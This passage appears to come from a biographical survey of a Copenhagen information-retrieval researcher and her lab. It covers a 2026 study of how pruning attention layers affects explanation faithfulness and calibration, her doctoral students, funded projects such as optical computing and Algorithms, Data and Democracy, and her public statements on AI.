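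Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. Even a convincing explanation can be unfaithful. For example, a program might reject a claim because of the word "shocking" but explain that the evidence contradicts the claim. The same four researchers compared explanation methods in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020). In 2023 Atanasova led *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, with Lioma among five co-authors. The paper is about checking the reasons that models give in ordinary sentences.

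### What pruning does to explanations

Pruning means removing parts of a trained model to reduce the computing power it needs. Language models process text through a stack of layers, including attention layers, which update the representation of each word using other words in the text. Attention layers use a lot of computing power, and earlier research had shown that engineers could remove up to a third of them with little loss of accuracy. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), Tropeano, Maistro, Ruotsalo and Lioma examined what else changes when these layers are removed. The Danish project Algorithms, Data and Democracy (ADD) funded the work.

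The researchers used five models: Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen-3 4B and Qwen-3 8B. The eight datasets covered multiple-choice questions, yes/no questions, the sentiment of tweets and film reviews, and whether one sentence follows from another. They removed up to 16 attention layers from each model, one at a time, starting with those that changed their input least.

To explain model output, they used two feature attribution methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score each part of the input by its influence on the output. LIME makes many altered copies of a text, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Kernel SHAP estimates how much each word contributes on average when it is added to different combinations of the other words.

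One test of such an explanation is to delete the words that it ranks highest. If they really mattered, the model should become much less confident in its answer. Comprehensiveness measures this drop:

comprehensiveness = 1/(b + 1) · Σ [m(x) − m(x without r(k))]

Here m(x) is the model's confidence in its answer for the full text x, and r(k) is the set of top-ranked words deleted at step k. The study used five steps (b = 5), from the top 10% of words to the top 50%. The sum also includes a step 0, where no words are deleted and the drop is zero. Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that a film review is negative, and its confidence falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 as more words are deleted. The drops add up to 1.8, and dividing by the six steps gives a score of 0.30, where a higher score is better.

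Sufficiency is the reverse test, which gives the model only the top-ranked words. If they are enough to support the answer, the model's confidence should hardly fall, so a lower score is better.

The team also measured calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They sorted answers into ten bands by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. For example, if a model gets 75% of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 60% of 40 answers right at 60% confidence, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

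Accuracy mostly held up well. With eight layers gone, it had usually fallen by less than 0.06. Explanations often got worse anyway, as these LIME results show:

| Model and task | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, yes/no questions | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
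| Qwen-3 4B, yes/no questions | 0 | 0.851 | 0.476 | 0.248 |
| | 4 | 0.845 | 0.420 | 0.355 |
| Mistral 7B, film reviews | 0 | 0.689 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| | 4 | 0.769 | 0.042 | 0.006 |

Llama-3 is the most striking case. Removing one layer left its accuracy almost unchanged but cut comprehensiveness by more than three-quarters. With four layers removed, comprehensiveness was back near its original level, with most of the loss reversed. Checking only accuracy, or testing explanations only with four layers removed, would have missed the large drop at one layer.

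The Mistral result is harder to interpret. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that both measures depend on the model's confidence, so a general fall in confidence lowers both scores even if the explanations are no less faithful. This may have happened to Mistral, whose scores both fell, which is worse for comprehensiveness but better for sufficiency. A fall in confidence cannot fully explain the Llama-3 result at one layer or the Qwen-3 result, where comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose, so both got worse.

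The team judged that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. This was true of every combination for Mistral and both Qwen-3 models, but only half of those for Llama-3. Calibration worsened in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not in 30 of the 40, including all 15 that involved sentiment. On sentiment tasks, however, the Qwen-3 models' calibration improved. The team suggested that these models' confidence and accuracy had fallen together, which can narrow the gap between the two without improving the model.

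Accuracy was sometimes erratic too. On one set of film reviews, the accuracy of Qwen-3 4B fell from 0.861 to 0.734 with eight layers removed, rose to 0.828 with twelve removed and fell to 0.521 with sixteen removed. The paper's text places the recovery at sixteen layers, but its table shows it at twelve.

The researchers also asked four people to mark the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts. The overlap between these words and the models' explanations stayed fairly stable as layers were removed. A pruned model's explanations may therefore look as sensible as before while describing its behaviour less accurately. However, the four people often disagreed about which words were relevant, so this part of the evidence is weaker.

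Tropeano and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness and calibration throughout pruning, and stopping the pruning or restoring a layer if either gets much worse. The advice is sensible, and testing calibration takes fairly little computation. Testing faithfulness takes more. The experiments took over 6,000 hours of processor time, even though the team used only 200 sampled texts per dataset to test faithfulness.

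The models were also small by 2026 standards, and the team used only one prompt for each task and one way of choosing layers. The results may therefore not carry over to the largest models or to other kinds of pruning. In at least one case there was little to explain, because even before pruning Llama-2 scored 0.494 on a set of film reviews with two possible answers, no better than guessing.

The faithfulness measures themselves are also open to some doubt. Tropeano and his co-authors cite a 2023 paper by Brian Barr and colleagues, who found that such measures often give conflicting results about which explanations are good. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a Copenhagen thesis supervised by Augenstein and Atanasova, argues that no single measure is enough for every type of explanation and task. This is a general warning and not direct evidence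 against comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but it is a good reason to put more trust in the cases where both scores got worse than in those where only one did.

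## Research group, doctoral students, funded projects and public statements on AI

Lioma built her research group at DIKU with the DKK 4.5 million Freja fellowship, according to *Externally Funded Research Projects*, her own list of grants. The group has three other senior members. Ingemar Cox, a professor who also has a post at University College London, was one of her co-authors on FindZebra. Maria Maistro, an associate professor, won an early-career award for diversity, equity and inclusion from SIGIR in 2023. Tuukka Ruotsalo, also an associate professor, joined in October 2020. The DIKU IR Lab site also lists a postdoctoral researcher and six doctoral students.

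For most of its history the group was called the Information Retrieval Lab. The university now calls it the Inference & Retrieval Lab, which has the same initials. The change seems recent, since Rampisela still thanked the "Information Retrieval (IR) Lab" in the thesis she submitted in May 2025. The university does not explain the new name, but it fits the group's current work better. Inference is the process by which a trained model turns an input into an output, and the University of Copenhagen's *Inference & Retrieval Lab* page lists language models and AI agents ahead of search and recommendation.

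The group also works with signals from the brain and body. In 2025 Vadym Gryshchuk, Maistro, Lioma and Ruotsalo received a best-paper nomination at a conference on multimodal interaction for work on recognising emotional states from brain data and images. Other doctoral students study AI safety, how to find similar items quickly in large collections, and how to run language models more efficiently.

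### Competition results

The group came second in Spotify's track-skipping contest, in which each system received the first half of a listening session and had to predict which tracks the user would skip in the second half. The university dates this result to 2018, but the contest was part of the 2019 WSDM Cup, a set of competitions attached to a conference on web search and data mining, and the DIKU IR Lab announced the result in May 2019.

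In *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading*, Christian Hansen (2021) explains that skips are useful to a music service because skipping a track is a fairly clear sign that the listener doesn't want it, while letting it play may only mean that nobody is paying attention. The Copenhagen team made its predictions with several recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps.

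The group also took first place in two fact-checking tasks at CLEF, according to the University of Copenhagen. The 2018 task was to judge whether political claims were true or false, and the group's entry used a neural network that drew on outside sources as evidence. The 2019 task covered an earlier step in fact-checking, ranking the sentences of a political speech by how much they needed checking. For example, "My dog is brown" is a factual claim, but few people would want it checked.

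The university also reported in 2019 that the group had built software that read text 43% faster than Google's published results, with the same accuracy. The system learned to use punctuation to skip unneeded words. It belonged to a generation of recurrent networks that developers have since largely replaced, so its speed matters less now than the idea of saving computation.

### Doctoral students

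An older University of Copenhagen staff profile lists Lioma's doctoral students up to 2018 and their co-supervisors. For the later students in this table, the theses list the supervisors.

| Student | Doctorate | Subject | Supervisors with Lioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper Petersen | 2013–2017 | Search, including ways to display results | Simonsen |
| Niels Dalum Hansen | 2014–2018 | Probably computational epidemiology | Cox |
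| Brian Brost | 2014–2018 | Comparing search rankings on live users | Cox |
| Dongsheng Wang | Thesis 2020 | Neural networks that represent meaning | Simonsen |
| Casper Hansen | Thesis 2021 | Compact codes for search and recommendation | Stephen Alstrup, Simonsen |
| Christian Hansen | Thesis 2021 | Music recommendation, fact-checking and speed reading | Alstrup, Simonsen |
| Pepa Atanasova | Thesis 2022 | Explaining how models reason over text | Isabelle Augenstein (principal), Simonsen |
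| Theresia Veronika Rampisela | Thesis 2025 | Fairness measures for recommender systems | Maistro, Ruotsalo |

The subjects given here for the three earliest doctorates are inferred from the students' joint papers with Lioma and from her grants, not from the theses. Niels Dalum Hansen's subject is the least certain. From 2014, the year he started, Lioma had a grant for an industrial PhD on infectious disease surveillance and vaccine effectiveness, and the two later wrote a paper with the epidemiologist Kåre Mølbak.

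Lioma was Rampisela's principal supervisor, while Atanasova (2022) names Augenstein as hers in the acknowledgements of *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*. This fits the authorship of the explanation papers, most of which Lioma wrote with Augenstein's group.

Three more members of the lab completed doctorates. Lucas Chaves Lima finished in 2021 with a thesis on classifying and evaluating text by meaning, and Simone Borg Bruun and Zhan Su finished in 2024. The lab announced their defences without naming supervisors. Lioma very likely supervised Bruun, because they published together on insurance recommendations while Lioma held a grant from the insurer Alka on the same subject.

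In *Recommending Target Actions Outside Sessions in the Data-poor Insurance Domain*, Bruun, Lioma and Maistro (2024) trained models to recommend insurance products. They had data on about 44,000 users but only 16 products, and the website recorded few purchases because most customers preferred to buy by phone. They therefore trained the models on several visits per customer and on different kinds of action. These models outperformed the existing methods the researchers tested, and adding demographic data improved them further.

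The twins Casper and Christian Hansen wrote the two theses that are closest to the group's older work on search. Casper Hansen's thesis, *Representation Learning for Efficient and Effective Similarity Search and Recommendation* (2021), is about hash codes, which represent a document or a user as a short string of zeros and ones. A computer compares two documents by counting the positions where their codes differ, which takes only two processor instructions. For example, the codes 10110010 and 10110011 differ in one position, so the documents should be similar.

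Even so, comparing a code with millions of others takes time. One known shortcut is to cut each code into pieces. If two codes differ in at most r positions and each has m pieces, at least one pair of corresponding pieces differs in at most r/m positions, rounded down. For example, if two 32-bit codes differ in at most three positions and each has four pieces, at least one piece must be identical in both. The computer can then look up only the codes that share a piece. Casper Hansen trained codes specifically for this shortcut and found that some competing codes made the search about a third slower without finding better results.

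Christian Hansen's music research used two months of listening data from 200,000 people. He and his co-authors found that what people played depended on the time of day and the device, and that they were more likely to skip tracks far from their usual taste. A model that adjusted each user's profile to the situation ranked tracks better, with the largest gains in rare situations.

Simonsen was a supervisor for five of the eight students in the table, and both twins mention weekly meetings with him and Lioma. Birger Larsen, another long-term collaborator, worked with her mainly on document search. Augenstein has become a more important collaborator since 2019, and co-wrote all three of Lioma's papers listed by the Pioneer Centre for AI, a Danish research centre. Sara Marjanović, a doctoral student in Lioma's lab, led two of them, one on how instability in a model affects its explanations and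 the other on conflicting knowledge inside language models.

### Funded projects

Lioma's list of grants includes several large sums, such as DKK 117 million for a Danish big data centre. For projects with several partners, the sums cover the whole consortium, and her group's share was smaller.

QUARTZ, short for Quantum Information Access and Retrieval Theory, was a European training network for doctoral students that started in 2017 with about DKK 26 million in funding. Research in this field uses mathematics from quantum theory and does not need a quantum computer. Lioma's doctoral supervisor, van Rijsbergen, helped start the field with a book in 2004.

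One attraction of quantum theory is that it can handle measurements whose order matters. Suppose a traveller reads a page about an airline strike and then a page of cheap flights. The second page may seem less relevant than if the traveller had read it first. Quantum probability has this effect built in, whereas a model based on ordinary probability has to represent it separately, because the chance that both pages are relevant is the same in either order.

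QUARTZ funded Wang's doctorate, and he spent three months each with partners in Australia and Germany. His thesis, *Semantic Representation and Inference for NLP* (Wang, 2021), however, relies on conventional neural networks. One chapter returns to the problem Lioma studied of phrases like "red tape", using "hot dog" as its example.

Two projects from 2020 dealt with COVID-19. The Novo Nordisk Foundation funded work on assessing patients' risk in real time. Innovation Fund Denmark gave DKK 7 million to the larger project, whose partners included the Copenhagen hospital Rigshospitalet, for models that estimate how likely a patient is to become seriously ill. The models were for monitoring and triage, or deciding who needs care first. Calibration matters because doctors who rely on badly calibrated risk estimates may put the wrong people first.

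DOLORES, a project running from 2024 to 2028, aims to build a processor that uses light to run neural networks. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, and chips that do this with light could be faster and use less power than electronic ones. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, noise and low precision have limited earlier optical processors.

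In *Digital-analog hybrid matrix multiplication processor for optical neural networks*, Meng, Kong and colleagues (2024) addressed the limited precision of optical processors. Earlier processors represented both numbers in a multiplication by the brightness of light. If each number has 8 bits, the product can have about 65,000 levels of brightness, and a little noise can make one level indistinguishable from the next. The new processor sends one of the numbers as a series of on and off pulses, so each pulse produces at most 255 levels.

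To multiply 5 by 3, for example, the processor writes 5 in binary as 101 and sends the pulses on, off, on. A component on the chip multiplies each pulse by 3, so the detector should read 3, 0 and 3. If noise changes the readings to 2.8, 0.1 and 3.2, the electronics can still round them to the right values. The electronics then multiply the values by 4, 2 and 1, the place values of the binary digits, and add the results: 12 + 0 + 3 = 15.

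In a simulation with the same amount of noise, the older approach reached 3.6 bits of precision and the new one 8 bits. The team then built a chip and processed an image at 16 bits, with errors in about 18 of every 10,000 pixels. The chip also recognised handwritten digits as accurately as a desktop computer. The higher precision slows computation, because a 16-bit number needs 16 pulses instead of one. The researchers expect to recover some of that speed because the design needs less demanding electronics, but their experiment still used a laboratory oscilloscope to read the results.

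Engineers at the Technical University of Denmark led the work, and Lioma, Cox and Qiuchi Li were its Copenhagen authors. *Nature Communications* later published the paper. CORDIS's *Digital optical computing platform for neural networks* dates it to 2024 but gives the volume as 16, which is the journal's volume for 2025. The first version came out in January 2024, the month DOLORES began, which means much of the research must have taken place before the project. Lioma had held a smaller grant since 2020 for "speed of light search engines". The DOLORES partners are also working on compressing neural networks, which is close to her group's research on pruning. In December 2025, Chengpeng Xia joined her lab to work on optical computing.

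Algorithms, Data and Democracy (ADD) is the project most closely tied to Lioma's public role. Two Danish foundations, Villum and Velux, gave it DKK 100 million for ten years from 2021. Roskilde University's *100 mio. DKK for a new research project on data and democracy* describes a consortium of six universities led by Sine Nørholm Just, a professor of strategic communication. The researchers ask, for example, whether local authorities should use algorithms to predict which children are at risk of abuse. Part of the money pays for public debate, including "political laboratories" where politicians, businesses and interest groups bring practical problems to the researchers. Lioma took charge of the computer science part. ADD also funded Rampisela's entire doctorate.

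### Public statements on AI

In 2019, when she became a full professor, Lioma said that AI needed further improvement, "for instance to train it to become more realistic and ethical". She was impressed by Google Duplex, a system that made phone calls to book appointments, but said that for every such success one could easily find at least two cases where human-machine communication failed miserably. She urged researchers not to conclude that "Google has solved everything, I might as well go home". Her count of failures is out of date, since people now hold long and useful conversations with language models every day, though her call for more ethical systems has held up better.

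In December 2020, Lioma spoke about the SCIENCE AI Centre, which connects about 100 AI researchers across the University of Copenhagen's science faculty. In the university's *Breaking AI out of the computer science bubble* (2020), she said that research should be "a service to society, and not about surveillance". She added, "We want to make life easier for people, not replace them."

These are aims for researchers, who have limited control over what others do with their work. It can also be hard to distinguish service from surveillance. One of Lioma's grants, from 2016, was for a tool to help companies monitor what people posted about brands on Snapchat. Many people would accept that as market research, but others would object to software analysing their pictures and videos.

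She made her most detailed statement when ADD launched in 2021. In the University of Copenhagen article *Project hopes to ensure trust between citizens and algorithms*, she warned that choices that seem minor in the laboratory "can end up having enormous consequences to society". The article also set out three open problems she would work on.

One of Lioma's concerns was that search engines and social media unintentionally spread false content because it attracts clicks, which bring traffic. Christian Hansen's thesis supports her concern by citing research that false news tends to travel faster and reach more people than true news. Her description fits social media feeds better than search engines, which respond to a user's request, giving their operators more reason to provide accurate answers. The harm the feeds do is still hard to measure. In October 2025 the ADD project published a post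 arguing that nobody can understand the influence of social media without access to data.

Lioma also said that it was impossible to remove all bias from the data that society produces. If 90% of the doctors in a dataset are men, she explained, a translation program may learn to call every doctor "he", which would make it more biased than its data. Developers can correct this error, for example by making the program offer both pronouns, and they now train language models to follow rules about fair treatment. But correcting one bias can leave others in place. In the research group's 2025 experiments on fairness to users, groups of users with similar average results still included people whom the system served very badly.

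The remaining problem was ensuring that a model behaves in the real world as it did in the laboratory. Lioma connected this to overparameterisation, where a neural network has more adjustable numbers than it seems to need. Such a network could memorise its training examples, yet it often does well on new ones, and researchers do not fully understand why. Models have become much more useful outside the laboratory since 2021, but the guarantee she wanted does not exist. Her group's 2026 study of pruning found a related weakness in testing, since a pruned model could keep its accuracy while explanations of its output became less faithful.

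The lab's current page shows she is still interested in these problems. She asks how to narrow the gap between benchmarks and real data, how to make models follow human instructions more closely, and how to "encode human values in representation and inference". She also lists regulation, codes of practice and ways to tell the public about risks. These are research questions, and she does not say there how urgent she considers each risk or which rules she would support.

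In January 2026 ADD published a post by its researchers on "worrying flaws" in the measures used to evaluate AI fairness. The post covers the same subject as Lioma's work with Rampisela, Maistro and Ruotsalo. The four had made a similar case in October 2025, when they extended their advice on measures to AI used in science. However, ADD's news page lists no authors for the January post, so it is not safe to attribute it to Lioma.

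Lioma does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk from AI, or for or against any particular AI law. She held a grant with the university's Faculty of Law from 2021 to 2024 to study errors and accountability in digitised public decisions, but an interest in accountability is compatible with many views on both questions.
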